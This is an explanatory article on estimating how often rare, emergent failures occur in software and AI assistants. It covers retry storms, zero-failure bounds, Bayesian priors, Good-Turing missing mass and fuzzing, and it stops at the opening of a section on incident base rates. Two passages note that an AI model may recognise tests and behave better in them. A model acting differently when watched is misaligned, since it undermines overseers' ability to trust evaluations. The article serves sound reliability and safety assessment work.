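# Estimating the probability of rare emergent behaviour in complex software and AI systems

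## What is being estimated, and why ordinary testing misses it

Large software systems and AI models sometimes do things that nobody designed or foresaw. A cloud service may fail under a brief surge of traffic and stay down after the surge has passed. An AI assistant that has answered millions of requests sensibly may give one answer that does serious harm. People want to know how probable such behaviour is when they decide whether to release a system, how many people should use it and what safeguards it needs. The methods for estimating this probability come from software reliability engineering, statistics, the safety analysis of aircraft and nuclear plants, and AI safety research. The difficulty common to all of them is that the behaviour is so rare that a feasible amount of testing usually produces no example of it.

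### Rare, emergent and unanticipated behaviour

For estimation, behaviour is rare when it is so unlikely per use that a feasible number of ordinary tests will probably miss it. Rarity therefore depends on how many tests a team can run. Something that happens once in 50,000 uses is rare for a team that can run a thousand tests, but not for one that can run ten million. Behaviour is emergent when it belongs to the whole system, nobody designed it in, and an engineer examining the parts separately would not see it. Behaviour is unanticipated when nobody thought of it beforehand.

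These properties do not always occur together. *System-of-Systems Complexity* (2013) gives deadlock as an example of an emergent property, in which each of several processes waits for a resource that another one holds, so none can proceed. Deadlock is emergent because no single process contains it, but it is not unanticipated, since operating-systems textbooks have described the danger for decades. Conversely, a mistake in one date routine that spoils the output every 29 February may surprise everyone, but it is not emergent.

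*Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (Mogul, 2006) describes emergent behaviour as unexpected behaviour that is hard to predict from the behaviour of a system's components. Mogul expected the unwanted kind, which he called emergent misbehaviour, to become more common as software grew more complex, interconnected and widely spread. One of his examples was London's Millennium Footbridge, where walkers adjusted their steps to the swaying deck, which made it sway more. Another was the Ethernet capture effect, in which machines on a shared cable all follow the same rule for waiting after a collision, and one of them ends up monopolising the cable.

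Some readers of Mogul's paper thought these were just ordinary design bugs. In *11/3 Reviews*, a thread of seminar responses to the paper, Gomez (2009) argued that an architect who cannot predict a system's behaviour has built a buggy system. James Tavares added in the same thread that the category would keep changing as programmers learned from past failures. The computer scientist John Rushby partly agrees. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, he writes that such failures are probably just unexpected rather than emergent, and that a quality counts as emergent only until somebody learns to explain it.

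The objection is largely right, but it changes little for estimation, since a failure has the same probability whatever we call it. Emergence does limit what engineers can learn from testing parts separately. In Rushby's simple example, engineers verify that components A and B together deliver property P, and that A and C together deliver property Q. When all three run together, some behaviour of C that nobody considered disrupts the exchange between A and B, so P fails even though A and B both work correctly. No amount of testing A and B alone would have revealed this failure.

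More depends on whether anybody has named the behaviour. If somebody has, the unknown is a frequency. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets the problem up for an imaginary AI engineering assistant. The assistant M takes a project description x and suggests an action M(x); a detector C outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise; and D is the distribution of project descriptions. The quantity wanted is

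P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

Given C and D, this is a definite number, even if it is hard to find. But the Center concedes that it does not know how to build a detector with the necessary properties, and there is no detector for a kind of behaviour that nobody has listed. Rushby describes such a case, in which the designers never thought to require a property S. If they had tried to verify S, they would have found the failure. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of all kinds of behaviour not yet observed, and they can sometimes say something about its size without knowing what it contains.

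### Where the chance comes from

Software does not wear out like hardware, but it can still have a failure probability because the outside world feeds it a varying sequence of inputs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, starts from the fact that a program either meets its specification or does not, and any faults it has are there from the first day. Some inputs trigger a fault, so failures arrive at random times even though the program would give the same answer to the same input in the same state. The state matters because a fault can silently corrupt the program's memory and spoil a later output.

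When several processes run at once, the order in which their steps interleave also varies from run to run. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three in more than five trillion. *The Singularity Theory of Concurrent Programs* (2025) notes that the number of global states grows exponentially with the number of processes, which makes exhaustive checking infeasible for all but trivial systems. Code can therefore pass a test a thousand times and still fail in production on identical data.

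Language models add a second source of chance. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the surrounding software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same query can therefore produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a single sampled response to it shows a given behaviour. The probability per use is the average of the elicitation probabilities over all the queries users send, weighted by how often they send each one.

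That average can describe very different situations. A model with a rate of one in a million might misbehave every time on one query in a million and never on the others, or it might have a one-in-a-million chance of misbehaving each time it answers any query. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 ordinary queries 1,000 times each. This gives a million chances to see the fault if it is spread evenly across queries, but only a thousand if it is confined to one query in a million, because repeating a query then gives the same result.

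The weights in the average are the system's operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions it meets in real use. A probability of failure therefore always applies to a system under a particular profile. For example, a program might fail once in ten million ordinary requests and once in a thousand requests of some awkward type. If awkward requests make up 0.1% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is about 1.1 in a million. If a new customer raises their share to 5%, the rate rises to about 50 in a million, roughly 45 times as high, without any change to the code.

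Such a difference between the conditions of testing and those of use is called a distribution shift. Depoutovitch and Stumm (2006), in *Software Error Early Detection System Based on Run-time Statistical Analysis*, observe that bugs typically stay hidden until a new workload triggers them, and that the system then often keeps running with corrupt internal state and deteriorates. The shift can also be in something nobody thought to measure. According to *Predictable Software*, CNN.com had enough capacity for the peak load that once overwhelmed it, but could not adapt while the load doubled every five minutes. The site would have passed a test that reached the same peak gradually. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently.

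### Units, exposure and many uses

The probability of seeing a rare behaviour depends on the exposure, meaning the number of uses, hours or runs in which it could occur, so an estimate that leaves out the exposure cannot guide a decision. Suppose an assistant misbehaves once in a million queries and has a million users who each send 20 queries a day. Over a year, one user sends 7,300 queries and has about a 0.7% chance of encountering the behaviour. All users together send 7.3 billion queries in that year, so the operator can expect about 7,300 events, or one every 72 minutes. The behaviour is almost certain to occur at some point during the deployment.

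The conversion between a single use and many is short. Suppose that each use has the same probability p of producing the behaviour, independently of the others. One use passes without it with probability 1 − p, and n uses all pass without it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one occurrence is what remains:

P(at least one in n uses) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np) when p is small.

With p at one in a million, the formula gives:

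| Uses | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

A million uses produce one event on average, but some batches of a million contain two or more and about 37% contain none, so the chance of at least one event is 63% rather than 100%. The table also shows why ordinary testing misses rare behaviour. A team that runs 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of a clean result, but if it then releases the system into ten million uses, the event is nearly certain to occur. The team can run every test correctly and still miss the event, because it has tested only a thousandth as many uses as the system will get after release.

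Butler and Finelli use the same formula to convert between inputs and hours. If a program handles K inputs per unit of time, then n = Kt, and the chance of failure by time t is about 1 − e^(−Ktp). Solving for p gives p = −ln(1 − P)/(Kt), where P is the failure probability allowed for the whole period. A flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in a ten-hour mission. A limit of one failure in a billion such missions, the kind of target set for life-critical systems, then means a limit of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which is 360,000 times smaller than the limit per mission.

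The assumptions that p is constant and that uses are independent may not hold. Butler and Finelli point out that if p changes over time, as it does under a distribution shift, the problem gets harder because a tester must estimate a whole curve. Independence fails whenever uses resemble one another. In the example of 1,000 queries run 1,000 times each, the expected number of events is one whether the fault is spread evenly or sits in one query out of a million. But the evenly spread fault has a 63% chance of showing up at least once, while the fault in a single query has a 0.1% chance and, if it shows up, does so 1,000 times.

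### Overloads that outlast their cause

Metastable failures are the best-documented emergent failures in ordinary software, and they show how a system can have a hidden risk of rare collapse even when each part is sound. A temporary shock pushes the system into a bad state, and the system's own reactions keep it there after the shock ends. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) stress that the root cause is optimisations that work well in the common case, rather than a hardware fault or a particular bug.

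The standard example is a retry storm. In the version Huang and colleagues presented in their talk, a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Background interference cuts its capacity to 600. Requests begin to time out, clients send them again, and the load rises to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and clients keep retrying.

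Huang and colleagues prove that a system always recovers once the trigger is gone if its normal load is below its normal capacity divided by w, where w is the most that the system's reactions can multiply the imbalance between load and capacity. Retries that can double the load give w = 2, so the service in the example would be safe below 500 requests a second. At 700 it works normally but may not recover after a trigger. Operators deliberately run systems in this vulnerable range because it is cheaper. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 behind a cache that absorbs 90% of them, but it will be overloaded if the cache fails.

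Collapse therefore needs a high load together with a trigger that is large enough and lasts long enough, and a test that varies one thing at a time will rarely hit the combination. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), most of them at Amazon Web Services (AWS), say in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* that finding these failures by testing is infeasible unless engineers first narrow down the vast range of possible settings. They simulated a server that handles ten requests a second and normally receives five, with clients that wait five seconds and retry up to five times. A ten-minute surge raised the load to 15 requests a second. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but with room for 150 it was still stuck when the simulation ended, 30 minutes after the surge. This is probably because a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, three times as long as the clients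 wait, while a queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds. Few people would think to test whether a longer queue could cause a collapse, because it seems the safer choice.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute these failures to components that destabilise one another as each tries to stabilise itself. They also think that earlier work defined the problem too narrowly, as self-sustaining overload. On a large commercial gaming platform, they found a metastable failure in which the number of active servers kept oscillating. Engineers already knew about metastable failures, but an alarm set to detect overload could have missed this unlisted form. Similar feedback also occurs outside servers. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes groups of AI agents using a general taxonomy of emergence, which includes a class for systems with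 many feedback loops or adaptive agents.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 cases of metastable failure from 11 organisations, though a few are only plausible cases because the reports lacked detail. They attributed at least 4 of 15 major outages at AWS in a decade, or about 27%, to metastable failures. That figure covers one provider and counts only major outages, so it isn't a rate per hour of operation and can't be used in the formula above. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastability as a rare source of failure in distributed systems but a surprisingly common cause of the outages that make the news. A rare type of failure can account for a large share of major outages if it lasts for hours each time it occurs.

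### Chance and ignorance

An estimate of a rare event's probability involves two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance, such as which query arrives next or which token the software draws. The other is ignorance about the rate itself. Rushby thinks emergent misbehaviour always results from ignorance about what people will turn out to require of the whole system, how each component can behave, or how the components interact.

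A single average probability doesn't distinguish a known rate from an uncertain one, and the difference matters over many uses. Suppose an engineer knows that a behaviour occurs five times in a million uses on average. Over a million uses, the chance of at least one event is 99.3%. Now suppose she thinks it equally likely that the system has no flaw and that it has one that causes the behaviour ten times in a million uses. Her average probability for the next use is still five in a million, but her chance of at least one event over a million uses is only about 50%, because the flaw may not exist. Another 200,000 tests would reveal an existing flaw with a probability of about 86%, so she could learn a lot from them in the second case, but nothing about the rate in the first, where she already knows it. Her uncertainty about the flaw doesn't average out across copies of the system, because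 either all of them have it or none do.

Tests without a failure put an upper limit on the rate, while records of past incidents and replays of real use supply base rates, the frequencies of similar events in past cases. If the data contain no examples of the event, statisticians can extrapolate from the most extreme cases they have seen, or deliberately sample where the event is common and correct for the bias. Researchers can also analyse a model's internal workings without an example of the behaviour, engineers can break the path to an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each, and experts can give their judgement. Some events cannot be sampled at all, so estimates of their probability rest on indirect evidence and argument.

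## What tests without a failure prove

Many tests without a failure rule out high failure rates, because a system with a high rate would almost certainly have failed at least once, but they don't rule out rates so low that a clean run would be unsurprising. Statisticians can estimate the highest rate that is still plausible, which depends almost entirely on the number of tests.

### The upper bound after a clean run

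Suppose that n tests are independent, that they follow the operational profile, and that each has the same probability p of failure. All n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance, and takes that as the upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were higher than this bound, the tests would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch (1995) explained the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when they were publishing series of keyhole operations without a single death, and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The approximation is already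 close at n = 20, where it gives 15% and the exact formula gives 14%.

If an AI assistant completes a million test sessions without a harmful answer, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 3 in a million. At that rate, a billion sessions with users would produce about 3,000 harmful answers. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests give no grounds for choosing among the rates below the bound. The bounds were higher for the surgical series that Eypasch examined, because the series were small. None included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, yet the upper bounds ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations.

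For a different confidence level, a tester replaces 0.05 with the accepted chance of error α. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a guide for early clinical trials, gives the general form of the bound as 1 − α^(1/n), which is about −ln(α)/n for large n. The bound is therefore about 4.6/n at 99% confidence, compared with 3/n at 95%. To show that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, a team needs about 3,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence and 4,603 for 99%. If one failure occurs in a test of fixed length, the 95% bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

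The 95% describes the procedure, but it is easily misread as a 95% probability that the rate lies below the bound. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) distinguishes the two. The classical statement is about how often a system with a rate above the bound would have passed the test. To assign a probability to the rate itself, an assessor needs a prior, a probability distribution for what they believed about the rate before seeing any tests.

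A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass. A system whose true failure rate equals the limit has only a 5% chance of passing, and one with half that rate has a 22% chance. Even a system with a tenth of that rate will fail the test about a quarter of the time. A team therefore needs a system much better than the limit it hopes to demonstrate.

### One number instead of a bound

For some purposes, a bound is not the number needed. An operator budgeting for the cost of incidents needs the expected number of them, and the observed frequency doesn't help because zero failures in n tests gives an estimate of zero. Breitung and Maes (2015) begin *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* with a 2013 Canadian broadcast in which someone called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because no incident had ever been reported at the site.

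Bayesian estimates avoid the zero. The usual prior for a failure probability is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. They behave like a failures and b successes seen before the tests began. After n tests without a failure, the average of the updated distribution is

a / (a + b + n).

Laplace's rule of succession uses a beta prior with a = b = 1, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n sessions without a failure, it estimates the failure probability as 1/(n + 2). The Jeffreys prior uses a = b = ½, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, and gives ½/(n + 1). After a million sessions without a failure, the Laplace estimate is about one in a million and the Jeffreys estimate is about half that.

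There are other candidates. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, derived a minimax estimate, chosen to limit the worst possible error, which comes to about 1/(2.5n) when there are no events. They also describe a rule from explosives testing, 1 − 0.5^(1/n), which is the failure rate at which a clean run would have had an even chance. Applied to the same million clean sessions, the methods give:

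| Method | Rate per million sessions | Events in the next billion |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax | 0.4 | 400 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 500 |
| Explosives-testing rule | 0.69 | 690 |
| Laplace | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Rule of three (95% upper bound) | 3.0 | 3,000 |

All the estimates in the table use the same data. With no failures and a large n, the Bayesian estimate is close to a/n, so the numerator comes entirely from the prior and the tests determine only the denominator. If the million sessions had contained ten failures, the Laplace estimate would be about 11 in a million and the Jeffreys estimate 10.5, a difference of less than 5%. With no failures the two differ by a factor of two, and an assessor could make the estimate as low as she liked by choosing a smaller a. The Bayesian upper bound also depends on the prior, though less strongly. It is 3 in a million under the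 uniform prior and 1.9 in a million under the Jeffreys prior.

Breitung and Maes prefer the uniform prior because, on average, its intervals contain the true rate as often as they should and are as short as possible. But these averages weight all rates from 0 to 1 equally, which is the same assumption the uniform prior makes. That assumption is odd for well-made software, since it implies only a one in 1,000 chance that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 uses. Quigley and Revie object that the uniform prior pulls estimates for rare events upwards and makes them too cautious. They also think 3/n is far too pessimistic as a single best estimate, though it is sound as a bound.

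Software engineers can sometimes choose a better prior than a generic one. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine the results of random tests that found no failures with prior assumptions about the software and information about its inputs. The choice of prior is then an engineering judgement that others can challenge. If nobody can defend a particular prior, it is safest to report the bound along with estimates under several priors.

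### Why very small targets defeat testing

Butler and Finelli applied this arithmetic to life-critical software in 1993. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one machine should expect to wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 machines running in parallel, the expected wait is still 114 years. Demonstrating with 95% confidence that a system meets the target takes 3 × 10¹⁰ hours of testing without a failure, three times the average time between failures.

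Reliability growth models were meant to avoid this problem. Engineers test a program until it fails, repair the fault and test again, then fit a curve to the improvement. The curve gives an estimate for the latest version without a long test of it. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In program A1, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six bug removals. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures, and its slope implies that each repair divides the failure probability by about four.

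The target corresponds, as before, to a limit of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted line, program A1 reaches this limit once 23 bugs have been removed. The 23rd bug has a rate of about 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, so testers would need about 10¹⁴ inputs on average to find it. At ten inputs a second, finding that bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

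The line overstated how quickly A1 improved. Between the third and sixth repairs, the failure probability fell by a factor of only about 1.5 per repair, well short of four. But the slope makes little difference to the conclusion. Whatever the curve, the last bug that has to be removed must have a failure rate just above the target, and finding a bug that rare takes nearly as long as testing the finished program directly.

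Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. By its 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 seconds and had an estimated mean time to the next failure of 289 seconds. By its 130th, it had run for 74,364 seconds and the estimate was 1,054 seconds. The total running time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the estimate had grown less than fourfold. Faults that occur often tend to show up early, and removing them helps most. The faults that remain take longer to find and improve reliability less when removed. In Adams's 1984 data on large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear about once in 5,000 years of running.

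Rare faults can be important collectively even when each is negligible on its own. They also explain why a heavily tested program can keep failing in new ways for years after release.

A bad repair can introduce a new fault of any size, but growth models generally assume that every repair works or smooth out the effects of those that don't. Littlewood thought this the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software, whatever the reliability target. His conservative remedy was to treat a repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last change.

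He and Lorenzo Strigini had shown in 1993 how little even a long clean record promises. If a system has run for t hours without failure, they calculated, it has about an even chance of surviving another t hours. One way to see this is to assume a constant failure rate λ and to treat all rates as equally plausible beforehand. After t clean hours, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−λt). Averaged over all the rates, the chance of surviving a further s hours is

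t / (t + s),

which is one half when s = t. For a 90% chance of surviving, the future period can be only a ninth as long as the clean record, and for a 99% chance only a ninety-ninth. A year of clean running therefore supports 99% confidence in about the next four days. Here too the prior matters: with a Jeffreys-type prior, the chance of surviving another t hours is about 71%. An assessor would need strong evidence from outside the test to claim much more than that.

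Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such low failure rates. They also rejected the assumption that redundant versions of a program fail independently, which might have offered another way to establish them. Their argument covers only what testers can demonstrate before release. A system may still be that reliable, and Littlewood notes that some have achieved such reliability in service.

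### Targets that testing can reach

Many systems have much less demanding targets. The protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, shuts down the reactor when something goes wrong. It was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The assessors agreed that the evidence supported only one failure in 1,000, and a reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that this was enough. Demonstrating the stricter figure with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free demands. Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of this kind on the Sizewell software after it was licensed.

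Computers have since made such numbers routine for small programs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated test rig at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine would take under eight minutes to run the 4.61 million failure-free tests needed to show, with 99% confidence, that a program fails on at most one input in a million. If a program takes only three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags, it has about 134 million possible inputs, and the same machine can try all of them in less than four hours, which leaves no sampling error.

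The rig spent most of its time checking answers. The software alone could process about a million cases a second per core. The rig's speed therefore depended on an automatic oracle, a program that decides whether each output is correct. For many systems, such as AI assistants that answer open-ended questions, nobody can write one.

Butler and Finelli acknowledged that very slow systems could be tested faster than real time. Their formula for the expected test time is RKt/P, where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs the system handles per hour in service, t is the length of the mission and P is the failure probability allowed. With R fixed at a tenth of a second and the same 10⁻⁹ target, a system that takes ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. One that takes an input every hour needs about 32 years, and one that takes an input every month needs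 16 days. They warned that the estimates for slow systems are optimistic, because such systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody still has to check the result.

Running many copies in parallel also shortens the test. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, by Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), tabulates the failure-free operation needed to support the safety levels in an international standard for industrial equipment. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in 100 million hours takes 300 million hours without a failure. That is about 34,000 years for one machine but only 125 days for a fleet of 100,000. An assistant that answers 20 million queries a day would need 150 days without a failure to support a limit of one in a billion queries with the same confidence. Systems usually get this much use only after release, so users bear the risk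 while the evidence accumulates.

Automated cars became the best-known example of the problem because road miles accumulate slowly. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, uses the human record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its standard. By the rule of three, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take them 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could show that its injury rate is no higher with 3.9 million injury-free miles, or about two months of driving. But a good injury record shows that the death rate is also low only if the two rates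 rise and fall together in automated cars as they do in human driving.

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge without specifying a complete prior distribution. A full Bayesian analysis requires one, which usually adds assumptions that nobody can justify, according to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. An engineer may be able to defend only one statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes how the method then uses the prior that fits this statement and gives the most pessimistic result.

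For example, an engineer wants to show that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses. From its design and history she is 90% sure that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000. The most pessimistic prior puts that 90% exactly at one in 100,000, the highest rate her statement allows, and so the one least helped by clean tests. It puts the other 10% just above one in 10,000, where the system misses its target but has the best chance of passing the tests anyway. Each clean test then favours the better rate slightly. If ε is the better rate and b the limit, the odds that the system meets its target after n clean tests are about

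(0.9 / 0.1) × e^(n(b − ε)).

For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 8,300 clean tests, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. If she is only 50% sure beforehand, she needs about 32,700, so a prior that weak does not reduce the number of tests. If she is 90% sure only that the rate is below the limit she wants to show, ε equals b and no number of clean tests raises her guaranteed confidence. The worst-case prior then puts the good and bad rates so close together that tests cannot tell them apart.

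*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the method could reduce road testing to a feasible amount for a developer who already has fairly high confidence in the car. One possible source of that confidence is knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes, but *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that even small software changes can shift behaviour enough to make such knowledge unrepresentative. The calculation is conservative about everything except the engineer's initial statement of confidence, so if a stated 90% is too high, the result will be overconfident too.

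### Kinds of failure never seen

So far the tester has known what counts as a failure. A different method is available when auditors sort whatever they see into kinds and want the chance that the next session will show a kind that has never appeared. That chance is the missing mass. I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations:

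missing mass ≈ f₁ / n.

Suppose auditors set aside one of their n sessions and compare it with the others. It looks new if no other session is of the same kind. If they repeat this for every session, f₁ of them will look new, one for each kind that occurs exactly once. The share f₁/n is a good guide to the chance that the next session will be of a new kind.

Let kind i have probability pᵢ. After n independent sessions, the expected missing mass, or total probability of the unseen kinds, is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all kinds. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, the expected value of f₁/n is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term in the second sum has one fewer factor of (1 − pᵢ), so f₁/n overestimates the missing mass on average, by less than 1/n. The auditors can calculate this estimate without listing the unseen kinds or guessing how many there are.

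Suppose auditors have assigned each of 200,000 sessions to one kind of behaviour and found six kinds that occurred only once. The estimated probability that the next session will show a new kind is 6/200,000, or 3 in 100,000. If the operator serves a million sessions a day, about 30 a day will show behaviour outside the auditors' current catalogue. Some of those 30 may show the same new kind. Over the next 200,000 sessions, the auditors should expect to add at most about six kinds, because each discovery lowers the probability that a later session will show a new one.

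Six is a small count, and another audit of the same size could easily have found three or ten. If such counts follow a Poisson distribution, as is usual for rare events, a 95% range for the missing mass is roughly 1 to 7 in 100,000. If no kind had occurred exactly once, the estimate would be zero, which is no more believable than a failure rate of zero after a clean test. A count of zero is compatible with an expected count of about three, so the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.5 in 100,000.

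Marcel Böhme applied this method to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software under test and watches for crashes. In *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018), he modelled fuzzing on the way ecologists sample species in a habitat. The species can be branches or paths in the code, and an input that reaches a new one counts as a discovery. When a fuzzing campaign has found no bugs, the estimated chance that the next input makes a discovery serves as an upper bound on the chance that it exposes an error, which is called the residual risk. This assumes that an input that exposes a new error also reaches something new in the code.

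The estimate requires the sampling to stay the same throughout, but most modern fuzzers are adaptive. A greybox fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and generates variations on it, so its chance of reaching neighbouring code grows as the campaign goes on. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz, 2021) reports that risk estimates designed for non-adaptive fuzzing were systematically and substantially too low, and that an engineer who relied on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of risk they indicated.

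Part of the explanation is probably that once the fuzzer has found a rare path, variations on the same input take that path repeatedly, so it soon drops out of the count of kinds seen once. The count then falls even though much remains undiscovered. Böhme and his colleagues proposed new estimators that allow for this bias. The same difficulty should affect people who attack an AI model to find its weaknesses, since they also return to whatever has just worked.

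Even without the bias, the result would apply only to inputs generated by the fuzzer. Users send different inputs, so a residual risk of one in a million per generated input is little guide to the risk per use. Fuzzing is good at finding errors, and an unnatural mix of inputs helps with that.

### How a clean record misleads

All of these calculations assume that each test is drawn independently from the conditions of use, but tests often repeat one another. If all the tests pass in the earlier example of 1,000 queries run 1,000 times each, the bound is 3 in a million for a fault spread evenly across queries, but 3 in 1,000 for one confined to certain queries. The team can choose between these bounds only if it knows how faults arise.

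Test results can also depend on one another when a system has memory. Ladkin and Littlewood consider a client who offers an assessor records of about 100 million failure-free hours on a real-time operating system. The hours are not separate trials, because the system keeps internal state. At best, each run from start-up to shutdown counts as one trial with one enormous input, which will probably never recur exactly. Even a restart may not give an independent trial. The Linux kernel, for example, deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared to seed its random numbers. An AI assistant that carries notes from one session to the next raises the same problem.

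The total number of tests can hide an error in the operational profile. When awkward requests make up 0.1% of traffic, as in the earlier example, a million clean tests include only 1,000 of them, so the failure rate for awkward requests could still be 3 in 1,000. If their share then rises to 5%, the overall failure rate could be 150 in a million, 50 times the bound the team calculated. Counting tests separately for each important type of request would have shown how few involved awkward ones.

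Sometimes tests omit a condition because nobody thought to list it. In another case that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Tests with the signal present would not have revealed this dependence, however many were run.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in future use must be identical to that in the record, since a single unfamiliar input, such as one that switches the software into a maintenance mode, can cause repeated failures. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every use of the method. Ashmore is less strict, and argues that an estimate correct to within a factor of ten still helps designers decide which part of a system to improve. He suggests testing under several plausible profiles.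 That seems the better policy for modest targets, where a factor of ten is tolerable, but it gives little assurance when the claimed failure rate is tiny and one overlooked condition could account for most of the true rate.

The bound from a clean record also depends on reviewers noticing every failure. If they catch only one harmful answer in ten, a million sessions without a detected failure give an upper bound of 30 failures per million sessions instead of 3. If they always miss one kind of harm, the record puts no bound on that kind. A similar problem arises if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, because its behaviour in tests is then poor evidence of its behaviour elsewhere.

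A more common problem is changing the system after testing. When a test reveals a failure, the team naturally repairs the fault and starts again, and it may do this several times before it gets a clean run. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly at the limit and the repairs have no effect. Each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 40%. If a report describes only the final run, readers won't know about the earlier failures. Test exposure from earlier versions also doesn't automatically count towards the new one. For an AI assistant, a new version of the model or new standing instructions can change the behaviour that the team measured.

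Good's estimate also depends on how finely the auditors divide behaviour into kinds. If they treat every odd refusal as a separate kind, f₁ might rise from 6 to 20 and the missing mass from 3 to 10 in 100,000, even though the assistant hasn't changed. They should settle the categories before they look at the sessions.

The missing mass also does not measure severity. The next new kind of behaviour may be a harmless formatting quirk or a serious leak of private data, and a low figure is no reassurance if the unseen kinds include a catastrophic one. Auditors who can recognise severe harm in any form can do better by counting all of it as one kind of event, including forms nobody has imagined, and applying the rule of three. If none of their 200,000 sessions contained severe harm, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 1.5 in 100,000 sessions. At a million sessions a day, that bound still allows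 15 cases a day.

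## Base rates from incidents and from replayed use

A clean test record gives only an upper bound on how often a behaviour occurs. If similar systems have already misbehaved, an analyst can start from the base rate in a group of past cases, called the reference class. For AI models, these cases come from incident reports, monitoring, and replays, in which a developer runs a new model on conversations real users had with an older one.

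### From a count of events to a rate

An estimator chooses past cases similar to the one she wants to predict, counts the events among them, and divides the count by the exposure. She then adjusts this rate for known differences between the past cases and the new one.

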